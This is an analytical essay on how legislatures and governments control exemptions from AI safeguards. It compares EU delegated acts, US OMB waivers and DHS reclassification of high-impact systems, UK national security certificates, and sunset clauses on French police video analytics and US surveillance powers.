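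Both Houses had already debated the scheme itself when they passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, and the previous Conservative government had proposed the same idea, so no party had a reason to oppose it. But the procedure did not settle the doubt about the Land Registry. A member who wanted counter-terrorism police on the list and the Land Registry off it could not vote for that, and had no way to find out why the Land Registry was there.

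Jones could not answer in public because of secrecy, but that does not justify leaving Parliament without an answer. Members of the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the British intelligence services, can see secret material. A drafter could require the minister to give that committee the reasons for each entry, and require the committee to tell both Houses, before they vote, whether it finds those reasons adequate.

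### How the AI Act renews the Commission's power

Article 97 of the EU AI Act governs the Commission's power to make delegated acts, including those that change the high-risk list. Before adopting one, the Commission must consult experts from every member state. The act then cannot take effect until the objection period of three to six months ends, unless the Parliament and the Council both say sooner that they will not object.

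The Parliament uses these "early non-objections" under many EU laws, often when the Commission wants to move quickly. It adopted 36 for delegated acts between 2019 and 2024. The activity report attributes some of them to crises such as the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, but also criticises the Commission for adopting many acts late. The Parliament could also clear a change to the AI Act's safeguards early if the Commission presented it as urgent.

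The Commission holds the power for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on the power at least nine months before that period ends, by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the period ends, so by about the start of May 2029. The same happens every five years after that.

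Either institution can also revoke the power at any time. Revocation does not cancel delegated acts already in force, so it would stop the Commission from loosening the rules further but would not restore a safeguard it had loosened before. Gallinella and Christiansen (2024), in *Delegated Rule-making in Times of Crisis*, found that neither institution had ever revoked a delegation under any EU law. A drafter who wanted a real review every five years would reverse the default, so that the power ended unless both institutions voted to renew it.

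### Does a veto need to be used to work?

Low rejection rates could mean that legislators were not paying attention, or that ministers dropped or changed whatever a legislature would reject. Kaeding favours the second explanation for the EU, arguing that the Commission will make concessions to avoid open conflict with the Parliament. In two earlier cases, on animal testing and on seatbelts for children in aircraft, parliamentary committees drafted objections and withdrew them once the Commission indicated that it would make the changes they wanted. AUSPUBLAW's *Delegated Legislation and Democracy* (2020) similarly argues that the Australian government corrects problems raised in the Senate committee's reports because it wants to avoid a formal disallowance.

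Gallinella and Christiansen are more sceptical. They think the Commission largely controls the process, and they cite early non-objections and the rarity of vetoes. Kaeding himself concedes that hidden influence is very hard to observe, and two cases are weak evidence of a general pattern.

The threat must also be credible. The Commission lost a vote as recently as July 2026, but no British minister has lost one on an instrument in the Commons since 1979. Withdrawn drafts would be one sign that British ministers were nonetheless backing down in private. The Hansard Society's *Statutory Instruments Dashboard* counted 459 instruments laid in the session that began in November 2023. Ministers withdrew seven and laid six of those again. Some of the six may have been improved, and the count misses any changes ministers made before laying an instrument. Still, it gives little support to the idea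 that ministers often retreat once Parliament has seen a draft.

The European evidence may also not apply to policing because it comes from subjects that outsiders can monitor more easily. Kaeding says that MEPs rely on outside groups to follow a technical subject for years and tell them when something is wrong. The vetoes he lists concern subjects such as baby food, cadmium in lighting and investment products, where companies or consumer groups have the knowledge and motive to do this. Few outsiders know how a police force's software works, and the people on its watch lists may not know they are on them. Scrutiny through informal pressure is therefore likely to be weakest for the safeguards that carve-outs remove.

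Parliamentary committees seem to have more influence before a power becomes law. The Lords Delegated Powers Committee probably helped remove the word "vary" from the power over automated decisions, because the government could change the bill without losing anything it urgently needed. By the time regulations arrive, the power is law, the department has made its plans, and Parliament can formally only accept or reject the whole text. The Study of Parliament Group told a 1996 inquiry that reports by the joint committee on statutory instruments had no direct effect on an instrument's progress through the Commons. The most that committee could hope for was that a member would table a motion.

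The Delegated Powers Committee's 2021 report, *Democracy Denied*, therefore focused mainly on bills. It argued that the main points of a policy belong in the Act, with only the details left to regulations. It also said ministers should declare when they introduce a "skeleton bill", one that leaves most of the policy to later regulations, and justify doing so. For an AI law, this would mean putting the safeguards and the conditions for lifting them in the Act, and leaving technical matters such as test methods to the minister.

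The choice of procedure still matters. *Living on a prayer (motion)* (Vangimalla and West, 2022) looked at how long debates lasted and suggests that members scrutinise instruments more meaningfully when they choose to debate them than when they have to. Making every regulation affirmative would therefore add many short, dutiful debates. Parliament would use its time better by applying the negative procedure to regulations that only add protection, and the enhanced procedure of the 2006 Act, including the committee's power to stop an order, to any that remove protection.

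Ministers would sometimes describe a loosening as a clarification to get the easier procedure. The 2006 Act also deals with this by letting a committee of either House insist on a stronger procedure than the minister proposed. The police would then wait several months for an exemption instead of several weeks. In a real emergency, the minister could use the made affirmative procedure and sign the exemption before Parliament votes on it.

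## Controlling exemptions granted to individual agencies

When a minister changes a safeguard by regulation, the legislature at least receives a copy, but many exemptions never reach it. In these cases, an official signs a document that releases one agency or system from a duty, and the only controls are what the official has to prove, who else sees the document and when it expires. The United States has detailed rules on such decisions, and there is a public record of how its agencies responded to the rules.

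### Where the American safeguards come from

Congress's laws on federal agencies' use of AI mostly require paperwork. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses. The AI in Government Act of 2020 directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to issue guidance on AI. The main safeguards are in that guidance, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21.

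A president can therefore rewrite the safeguards without asking Congress. M-25-21 replaced the Biden administration's memorandum, M-24-10, after about a year. It kept many of the duties but dropped the requirement to notify people when an AI-assisted decision went against them. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), it also dropped the explicit requirement to check whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups.

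The new memorandum, M-25-21, also moved the deadline for agencies to comply from December 2024, set by M-24-10, to 3 April 2026. It creates no rights for the public, so someone whom an agency's software misidentifies cannot rely on it to sue.

### What agencies must do

The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that affect rights or safety, provided the effect is significant or material, or has legal or binding force. An agency that uses such a system must:

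- test it before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions;
- complete an impact assessment, have someone in the agency who did not help develop the system review it, and have an official sign to accept the risk;
- monitor the system for harm and declining performance;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
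- let users and the public submit feedback.

If a system does not meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer has certified them, but the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable.

M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a "national security system". Federal law defines these mainly as systems for intelligence, code-breaking, military command and weapons, along with systems that hold classified information. The intelligence agencies are also exempt from the duties for high-impact AI in their other systems, and the Defense Department does not have to inventory its individual uses of AI. Other policies govern this work. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on one from June 2026, which also calls for closer partnerships with AI companies.

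### What a waiver requires

Suppose an immigration agency wants to use a face-matching app before anyone has independently reviewed its impact assessment. The chief AI officer can waive the review, but only for that app or a component of it. The waiver requires a written risk assessment specific to the system and its context. The officer must also find that the review would either increase risks to safety or rights overall, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

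The risk ground is narrow and sensible. For example, waiting for a human to confirm an emergency shutdown could cause the accident the shutdown is meant to prevent. The operations ground is looser because the memorandum does not define "unacceptable" or "critical", and an agency that wants to move quickly can usually describe a delay in those terms.

The procedure for granting a waiver is stricter than the test for one. The chief AI officer cannot delegate the decision, must certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and must reassess it if the system's use changes significantly. The officer has 30 days to send OMB the waiver's scope, justification and evidence. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons. If the use is secret, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* still requires the agency to publish how many uses have a waiver and how many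 requirements it has waived for each. An outsider could see, for example, that an agency had waived four safeguards for a secret system without learning what the system does.

No one outside the agency has to approve a waiver, and the official who signs it also has the job of promoting AI. The chief AI officer at the Department of Homeland Security was also its chief information officer, according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*. That official could waive safeguards for a system their own office had bought.

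### What agencies did at the deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the 3 April 2026 deadline. It reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the required entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies, and had retired four others or moved them out of deployment. The State Department retired one pilot but published nothing about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. NASA said its only high-impact system had the proper safeguards, although its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.

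Two agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying AI uses as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system, and the Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were Microsoft Copilot assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

The Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not published updated inventories. Several Justice agencies had already reported unfinished assessments, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Homeland Security had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. But agencies had known the deadline for a year, and most of the duties dated from 2024.

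Agencies almost never used waivers. None of the roughly 20 compliance plans that agencies published in 2025 reported one. At the deadline, FedScoop described a single waiver, at the Department of Energy, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had waived the independent review and noted that it had told OMB. It had also labelled the tool not high-impact, so the tool didn't need the waiver.

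Agencies probably used few waivers because they had easier options. They could relabel a system, return it to a pilot or miss the deadline, for which the memorandum sets no penalty. A waiver takes more work and leaves a signed record that the agency is operating without a safeguard. The unfinished reviews and missing inventories make it unlikely that waivers were rare because agencies found the safeguards easy to meet.

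### Reclassifying a system instead

M-25-21 presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including facial recognition in law enforcement, risk assessments of immigrants and decisions on federal hiring. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the chief AI officer why a particular use does not meet the definition of high-impact. This releases the system from every high-impact safeguard. The official does not have to show that the safeguards would do harm, and nobody has to renew the decision each year.

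The memorandum requires agencies to publish a summary and justification of each "determination" as well as each waiver, and a decision that a system is not high-impact is naturally read as a determination. But OMB's reporting guidance only directs agencies to publish waivers and does not mention determinations, so in practice an agency can exempt a system by reclassifying it, without the public explanation a waiver requires.

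In Homeland Security's revised AI inventory, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded an app that travellers use to verify their identity, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (July 2026). CBP gave no reason and deleted the safeguard details it had previously published. The department did explain its downgrade of a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud. It said the database was an advanced search function whose results were not a principal basis for any decision.

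These decisions depend largely on the phrase "principal basis". M-24-10 presumed that a listed use was risky if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. M-25-21 applies the presumption only where the AI serves as a principal basis. An agency could therefore argue that its tool only informs an officer, so the presumption does not apply and no written record is required.

In January 2026, Homeland Security listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and another 46 that were presumed high-impact but that it determined were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. For most of the 46, the department's reason was that the AI only supported a decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that 110 uses across the government were presumed high-impact but determined not to be.

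The department did class 35 law enforcement uses as high-impact, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The practice of leaving tools out of such categories began before the Trump administration. In 2024 the department cut the share of its uses that it classed as affecting safety or rights from 33 to 20 per cent, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. Just Security criticised the department at the time for treating human review as a reason to leave tools out, since people tend to defer to automated results.

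One of the 46 systems is ELITE, which the software company Palantir built for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The department says ELITE only extracts addresses from records such as warrants, and that officers check each lead before acting. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites reporting, based on internal ICE documents, that the tool can map potential deportation targets, compile dossiers and score how likely an address is to be current. The paper also cites sworn testimony from officers indicating that ICE uses the tool to find "target rich" areas. If that is right, ELITE helps determine which neighbourhoods officers visit, and they check individual addresses only after that choice has been made.

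Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls the human-review defence a fallacy. The defence is also hard to reconcile with M-25-21, under which a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. But the memorandum does not specify how much reliance on the software is too much, so American agencies decide for themselves when a human has done enough that the safeguards no longer apply. A British minister would need to make regulations to settle that question.

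FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, told all agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work provides their own justification for the decision. That is fair if the official does this review, but an official with 400 summaries to read by Friday is unlikely to do it.

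Agencies need a way to remove the high-impact label from uses of AI that don't warrant it. An office assistant such as Copilot seldom decides anyone's rights, and the personnel office said some agencies had treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would be harder to evade, but it might also cover an ordinary search tool.

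A drafter could instead have the law presume that a tool is a principal basis for decisions if officials follow its recommendation in nearly every case, even if they follow it because it is usually right. This presumption would matter more as systems improve, because officials will have less reason to disagree with them. Under the present wording, an agency can rely on an AI system almost completely, yet the system stays out of the high-impact category because officials sign the decisions.

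### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify, a face-matching app, is an example of a system that an agency has accepted as high-impact. An ICE officer photographs someone in the street, and the app sends the image to matching systems run by CBP. It can also send fingerprints and photographs of identity documents. DHS justifies the app in its *AI Use Case Inventory* by saying that officers in the field often have little information and would otherwise have to search several databases to identify someone.

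ICE began using the app on 20 May 2025, seven weeks after M-25-21 replaced M-24-10. The earlier memorandum would have required the agency to finish the safeguards before deployment unless it had a waiver or an extension. M-25-21 allowed it to use the app without them for almost eleven months. In January 2026 ICE had still not finished the impact assessment or the monitoring plan, and it had no fail-safe and no appeal process for people the app misidentified.

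The department missed the April deadline for publishing an update. EconoTimes reports that an update dated 12 June still lists the app as deployed and high-impact, and says that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". The update includes no monitoring results or error rate. According to ICE's entry, the agency does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models.

That last point does not excuse ICE from testing, because M-25-21 directs agencies without access to a model to test it in other ways, such as by submitting queries and examining the results. ICE could photograph a few hundred volunteers in poor light and count the wrong matches. CBP may have run such tests, but the public has no figures from either agency.

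The inventory also does not reliably list every AI use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in February that the department's January inventory contained the required information. But an earlier audit by the department's inspector general found 66 AI uses that officials had left out of the public list without a formal justification. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal standards of transparency.

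ICE also plans to give local police a face-matching app that checks immigration status. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that more than a thousand agencies could get access, and *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reports that some already have it. M-25-21 binds only federal agencies. ICE remains responsible for the software it supplies, but the memorandum does not cover a local police force whose officer detains someone because of a false match.

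### Waiving a ban

Homeland Security has since given its chief AI officer a broader power. A revised directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the officer waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). One prohibition covers improper large-scale surveillance and predictions of people's future behaviour. In the same month, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people and flag possible crime or fraud in advance.

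Tom Bowman, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that the waiver requires no independent review by the department's privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, which should stop the officer from using them to avoid M-25-21's rules on high-impact systems. But M-25-21 has no list of banned uses, so the department's own prohibition may be the only rule against a practice that no other law forbids.

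There is no public evidence that the officer has used the power. Even so, a drafter should separate exemptions from tests and exemptions from bans. An agency may have a good reason to skip a test in an emergency, but a ban already reflects a judgment that the use is unacceptable, and the agency that wants the exception should not be the one to reverse that judgment.

### National security certificates in the UK

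Section 26 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lists the duties that a body can set aside for national security without anyone's approval. The exemption applies without a certificate under section 27, which only makes it very hard for a regulator or claimant to argue that national security did not require the exemption.

For AI, the exemption's most important effect is on people's rights. A body covered by it need not tell someone that a computer took a significant decision about them, or let them contest it. The exemption can also remove much of the regulator's power to inspect and enforce. The body still needs a lawful basis for processing data and must still assess the impact of high-risk processing. Section 27 provides certificates for general data processing, and sections 79 and 111 provide similar ones for law enforcement and the intelligence services.

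Only a Cabinet minister or one of two government law officers can sign the certificate. The Act does not require a formal application, consultation with the Information Commissioner or written reasons. The certificate can cover data that nobody has collected yet.

The minister must send a copy of the exemption to the Commissioner, who publishes the minister's name, the date and the text. The Commissioner must withhold some or all of the text if the minister decides that publishing it would harm national security, be contrary to the public interest or endanger someone. The Commissioner cannot overrule that decision. "Contrary to the public interest" is the loosest of the three grounds, and a drafter could drop it without exposing an operation or an agent.

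The number of certificates in the Commissioner's public record is a poor measure of how often public bodies escape the safeguards. One certificate may cover a single database or most of what a service does, and a body that relies on section 26 without a certificate does not appear in the record. Certificates, like reclassification in the United States, are the most visible instrument, but agencies can often do without them.

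### Designation notices

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added designation notices to the Data Protection Act 2018 as sections 82A to 82E, in force since November 2025. A notice allows police and an intelligence service to process shared data under the intelligence services' rules. Without one, a police counter-terrorism unit that runs a model with MI5 over shared travel records must follow the law enforcement rules for its part of the work.

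The change reduces what a force must do before it uses a model. Under the law enforcement rules, it must carry out a formal impact assessment for high-risk processing and consult the Commissioner if the risk would remain high. The intelligence services' rules only require it to consider the impact beforehand and take suitable measures. They also use the weaker test for automated decisions, which can be met if a person merely has an opportunity to influence the result.

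Getting a notice takes more steps than getting a certificate. The intelligence service must apply jointly with a body on the eligibility list that Parliament approved in 2025. They must describe the processing, including its purposes and means, and explain why national security requires the designation. The Secretary of State must consult the Commissioner before deciding whether it does.

The Commissioner's advice does not bind the minister, and the Act does not require anyone to publish it. The Commissioner publishes a record of each notice, including its end date, but the minister can withhold the notice's text on the same three grounds as for a certificate.

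### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Reasons | Publication | Duration | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US waiver | Written risk assessment for one system | Summary and justification; totals only for secret uses | No end date; yearly certification | None under the memorandum |
| US reclassification | Written explanation to the chief AI officer | Required by M-25-21, but often missing in practice | Until someone changes the label | None under the memorandum |
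| UK certificate | None required by the Act | Minister's name, date and text, subject to redaction | No statutory limit | A person directly affected, to a tribunal |
| UK designation notice | Applicants must explain the need to the minister | As for a certificate, plus the end date | Five years at most; yearly review | A person directly affected, to a tribunal |

The American waiver requires the best reasons, but the person affected has no way to challenge them. The British instruments allow a challenge, but it is hard for someone to bring one if they have never seen the reasons and may not know that the exemption applies to them.

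Waivers and designation notices also differ in what they exempt, which matters when software changes quickly. A waiver covers one application and needs reassessment if that application's use changes significantly, while a designation notice covers a type of processing. If the notice describes that processing broadly, the police and MI5 could replace a model that matches names with one that predicts who will travel to join a terrorist group, and the same notice would still cover them for the rest of its five years.

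A drafter could require each exemption to name the system it covers, in an unpublished annex if necessary, and to lapse when the agency replaces the model or uses it for a new task. A new model can be safer than the old one, so the rule should allow quick renewal based on new test results. The statute should treat any decision to move a system to a lower risk category as a waiver, with the same legal test, signature and published reasons, because an agency that cannot justify a waiver could otherwise reclassify the system to avoid needing one.

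## Setting end dates, and what happened when they arrived

A sunset clause ends a power, exemption or safeguard on a set date unless the legislature renews it, whatever has happened to the software in the meantime. For example, if a law lets the police scan crowds with an algorithm until 31 December, they must stop on 1 January unless the legislature acts. Supporters of the scanning therefore need a majority to keep it, whereas without the clause opponents would need a majority to stop it.

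Governments offer end dates because they make a contested power easier to pass, and hesitant legislators accept them hoping to see evidence before they vote again. France set an end date for its experiment with police AI, and its parliament has voted to extend the experiment three times since early 2025.

### The French video experiment

The law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics allowed police and transport operators to run algorithms on footage from cameras and drones, as an experiment, until 31 March 2025. The software looked for eight kinds of incident, such as an abandoned bag, a fire, a fall, a crowd surge or someone entering a closed area, and alerted an operator, who decided what to do. It could not recognise faces. A prefect, the government's local representative, had to authorise each use, and could do so only for events particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to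 people's safety.

Left-wing deputies challenged the law before it took effect. France's Constitutional Council upheld the experiment in *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023). It added that to make the system permanent, Parliament would have to draw conclusions from the evaluation and consider how well the software prevented harm, given the intrusion on privacy.

Parliament then tried to extend the experiment to March 2027 through an amendment to a transport security bill. The French constitution requires such an amendment to have at least an indirect link with the original bill, and on 24 April 2025 the Council held that this one had none. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group, cited the ruling in a later case. The rest of the bill became law four days after the ruling (Journal officiel, 2025). The ruling was strict, since the experiment covered trains and stations,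 but it concerned only procedure, and the Council did not decide whether the software worked or intruded too far.

| Date | What happened | Legal end of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 | The Paris Games law starts the experiment | 31 March 2025 |
| January 2025 | The evaluation committee's report becomes public | 31 March 2025 |
| 31 March 2025 | The end date arrives | Expired |
| 24 April 2025 | The Constitutional Council strikes down the extension | Expired |
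| 20 March 2026 | The 2030 Winter Games law revives the experiment | 31 December 2027 |
| 26 May 2026 | The Senate votes for a longer and wider experiment | 31 December 2027 |
| 21–22 July 2026 | Parliament adopts the "RIPOST" security law | 31 December 2027 |
| 14 August 2026 | The Constitutional Council upholds most of that law | 31 December 2030, once the law takes effect |

For almost a year, the police had no legal basis for running the software. The sunset clause worked as written only because the government had chosen the wrong bill for the extension. With a better choice, the experiment would have continued with hardly a break.

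The law that revived the experiment was supposed to prepare for the Winter Games of February 2030, but its end date fell more than two years before them, so Parliament was bound to face another request for an extension. Less than ten weeks later, the Senate adopted a security bill, the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026), which prolonged the experiment again.

The extension dropped out of the bill in the lower house, the Assemblée nationale, and members tabled amendments to restore it. In one, which the Assemblée published, they argued that the new version strictly kept the existing purposes. The extension was back in the joint text that both houses considered on 21 July, and Parliament finished voting that night, according to LCP's *Protoxyde d'azote, rodéos urbains, free parties* (2026).

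The Constitutional Council struck down several other provisions, as RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026) reported, but left the video clause in place. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) identifies the clause as article 50 of the published law and confirms that the experiment now runs until 2030. The bill set the end date as 31 December 2030.

### What the evaluation found

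A committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux, a former senior judge, carried out the evaluation that the 2023 law required. Its report became public in January 2025, about ten weeks before the end date, so Parliament had it in time for every vote on an extension.

The committee found that the software's performance varied with the operator, the setting, the position of the cameras and the kind of event. It was fairly good at detecting people or vehicles in restricted areas, poor at detecting fires and falls, and worse at detecting abandoned luggage. Of 270 alerts about abandoned objects from the national railway's cameras, 62 per cent were false, and operators considered only 21 of them relevant (about one in 13).

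These results had little visible effect on renewal. Laurent Nuñez, then the Paris police chief, had told deputies in September 2024, before the committee reported, that he favoured an extension. As interior minister in 2026, he was in charge of the bill that granted the longest extension. Members knew about the findings, since one speaker in a committee debate on the Winter Games bill at the Assemblée nationale mentioned both the Vigouroux report and a separate evaluation by two deputies, Martineau and Peu. But the 2026 security bill set no accuracy threshold and did not require police or ministers to drop the events that the software detected badly. Ministers could remove those events themselves, because a government decree lists what the software looks for.

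Supporters of renewal had some good arguments. The police did not start using the software until spring 2024, so they used it for only about a year of an experiment that nominally lasted 22 months. Cameras that a city installed years earlier to watch traffic may be badly placed for spotting a bag under a bench. Image recognition has also improved since 2024, so a poor result from an early product is weak evidence about its successor. The same speaker in the committee debate said that time had run short before the Paris Games and gave algorithmic video as one of two main examples. Police who expect to rely on the software in February 2030 need to buy it and train people well before then.

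Those arguments support repeating the test in the same places with better software and a clear measure of success, but they do not explain why Parliament widened the experiment before the revived version had produced any results. An amendment from the right-wing UDR group, also published by the Assemblée nationale, called the system "operationally useful" and proposed both the extension and the wider scope. The evaluation had supported that description for only some of the eight events.

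Parliament also never had to prove that the system was effective. In 2023, the Constitutional Council tied that requirement to a decision to make the system permanent, so Parliament can keep extending the experiment and argue that the requirement does not yet apply. By the end of 2030, a system first authorised for 22 months will have been "experimental" for more than seven years, including the gap. A constitutional court could give such a condition more effect by applying it to every extension.

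### More places and longer permits

The new law also expands where police can use the software. The earlier experiment was tied to events, which are temporary. The joint text in the Assemblée nationale (2026) record adds buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister chooses the eligible places by order, without a vote in Parliament, though a prefect's permission is still necessary.

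The experiment's purpose has not changed, as its supporters said, but in practice that purpose has not tightly limited its use. La Quadrature du Net points out that the authorities have found the required risk at Taylor Swift concerts, a music awards ceremony and Paris Saint-Germain football matches. Some of these choices were reasonable, since terrorists have attacked concerts and stadiums in France, but the same reasoning would cover most large stations, shopping centres and tourist sites.

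Permits in the joint text last for different periods:

- for an event, one month at a time;
- for a place exposed by exceptional circumstances, as long as those circumstances should last, up to three months at a time;
- for a permanently exposed place, as long as the permit for the cameras themselves;
- for drones, as long as the permit for the flight.

Camera permits in France normally last five years, so a prefect who authorised the software at a permanently exposed station in 2027 could cover the rest of the experiment with a single permit. In its summary of the published law, La Quadrature du Net mentions only the three-month permits and warns that prefects could renew them indefinitely. If the longer permit stands as Parliament drafted it, the group has understated the change, because the prefect would not need to renew it.

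The text requires prefects to suspend a permit as soon as its conditions are no longer met. This rule is useful for a concert, but it has less effect at a place that the minister has listed as permanently at risk, because the condition is unlikely to change there.

A temporary law can also serve as a model for another. In February 2026, the Assembly adopted a bill to let shops use similar software against theft until the end of 2027. The text published by the Assemblée nationale repeats the Olympic formula about detecting "predetermined events" in real time, which had been introduced less than three years earlier to address attacks on crowds. When the bill stalled, its sponsor, Paul Midy, added the same content to the security bill, but the joint committee of the two houses removed it.

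### A trial whose end date the public cannot calculate

The same security bill created a smaller trial in which algorithms analyse number plates to find vehicle movements that may reveal organised crime or vehicle theft. Only individually authorised staff in police and gendarmerie intelligence units may use the algorithms. The analysis may not include photographs of the people in the car, and an alert alone cannot justify a decision about anyone. According to La Quadrature du Net, the published law lets intelligence services analyse journeys in this way.

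The trial lasts three years from the day its implementing decree takes effect, but under the bill the government will not publish the decree. The public will learn whether the data protection authority's opinion was favourable, but may not learn when the three years begin or end. Secrecy is defensible for the search criteria and the position of the cameras, because both could help car thieves avoid detection. It is hard to see how the start date would help them, so the statute should require the government to publish it.

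The bill is more specific about what the evaluation must contain. The report has to give the amount of data collected, the number of suspicious movements detected and the number of investigations that followed, which would show how often alerts led to investigations. The justice ministry must write a section on whether the trial helped to punish offenders.

The report on the trial with the most intrusive software is due "during the six months" before the trial ends, so the government could deliver it on the last day. For two camera trials in the same bill, one for road crews' vehicles and one for private security guards, the report is due at least six months before the end, which gives legislators time to read it before they vote.

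### Powers that legislatures kept renewing

France had already been through a similar process with a law of July 2015, which let its intelligence services run algorithms on phone and internet connection data until the end of 2018 to detect terrorist threats. The first algorithm started in October 2017. That month, Parliament moved the end date to 2020, with almost no experience to judge by. In December 2020 it added another year, and in July 2021 it made the power permanent and extended it to web addresses. A law of 2024 started a new experiment, until 2028, that uses the same technique against foreign interference.

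Secrecy made evaluation harder there, because the government could not publish which plots the algorithms had helped to find. But secrecy does not explain the timing of the first extension. In 2015 the government could have asked for a later end date, or it could have waited until 2018 to seek the extension, when it would have had a year of results to show a committee with security clearance.

The best-known American example is section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. The data also includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search it. Congress passed section 702 in 2008 with an end date in 2012, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Twice, Congress could not agree in time and extended the section for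 a few weeks or months.

The 2012 renewal changed only the end date, but later renewals made other changes too. After a court opinion released in 2023 disclosed hundreds of thousands of improper FBI searches, the 2024 renewal banned most searches made only to find evidence of ordinary crime. An amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 tie. The 2024 renewal also widened the range of companies that must help with the collection. The end date gave critics a chance to bargain for some safeguards, but the government also used it to gain powers.

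Agencies also knew that collection would not stop at the deadline. A court approves the section 702 programme for a year at a time, and each approval stays valid until it runs out, even if the statute expires first. In April 2024 the Senate passed the renewal shortly after the midnight deadline, and collection continued under an approval that lasted until 2025. The 2024 law set the next end date for April 2026, but under the same rule, missing that deadline would not by itself have ended collection that day.

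A carry-over rule keeps an investigation from ending halfway through because Congress was too busy to act, but it also removes most of the pressure that an end date is supposed to create. A shorter carry-over period of perhaps 60 days, limited to named investigations, would protect current work without giving the whole programme another year.

### Powers that did lapse

Security powers do sometimes expire. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which was passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI obtain almost any business records relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. This power lapsed on 15 March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal. The law went back to an older version that covered only a few kinds of business, such as hotels, car rental firms and storage companies, but the FBI could keep using the broader power in investigations that had begun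 before that date.

Britain let a police power lapse in January 2011. The Terrorism Act 2006 had raised the maximum time that police could hold a terrorism suspect without charge from 14 days to 28, but the longer limit needed regular renewal by an order that both Houses of Parliament approved. The government that took office in 2010 renewed it one last time, for six months, while it reviewed the power, and then let it expire. The limit returned to 14 days without Parliament having to vote for a shorter one. The government kept draft emergency legislation ready in case it needed 28 days again.

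In both cases the authorities had stopped depending on the power. The National Security Agency had already shut down the phone records programme that made section 215 famous, and British police had not held anyone for more than 14 days since 2007. This suggests that end dates are better at removing powers nobody uses than powers agencies want to keep. That is worrying for AI, because once a police force has bought a system, retrained its staff and cut the jobs of the people who used to watch the screens, it can truthfully tell legislators that it cannot manage without the software. An end date has more effect if it arrives before then, which favours a short first term and a ban on dismantling the old method during the trial.

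John Finn, in his study of antiterrorism laws, *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010), also doubted that end dates reliably produce the careful second look that legislators promise. Neither his study nor the cases here show how often such clauses expire. The cases here are famous disputes, and clauses that expire quietly attract few researchers, so these examples probably make lapses look rarer than they are.

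End dates have worked better where a standing body does the reviewing. Since 1977, Texas has put end dates on most of its state agencies. A commission with its own staff examines each agency before its date, usually every 12 years, and the agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. Most agencies survive, often with changes, but Texas has abolished dozens. Closing a licensing board for a small trade is much easier than taking a power away from counter-terrorism police, so the Texan results would not fully carry over. The method could still be used for such powers, because the reviewers do not work for the agency and the examination happens even without public anger to prompt it.

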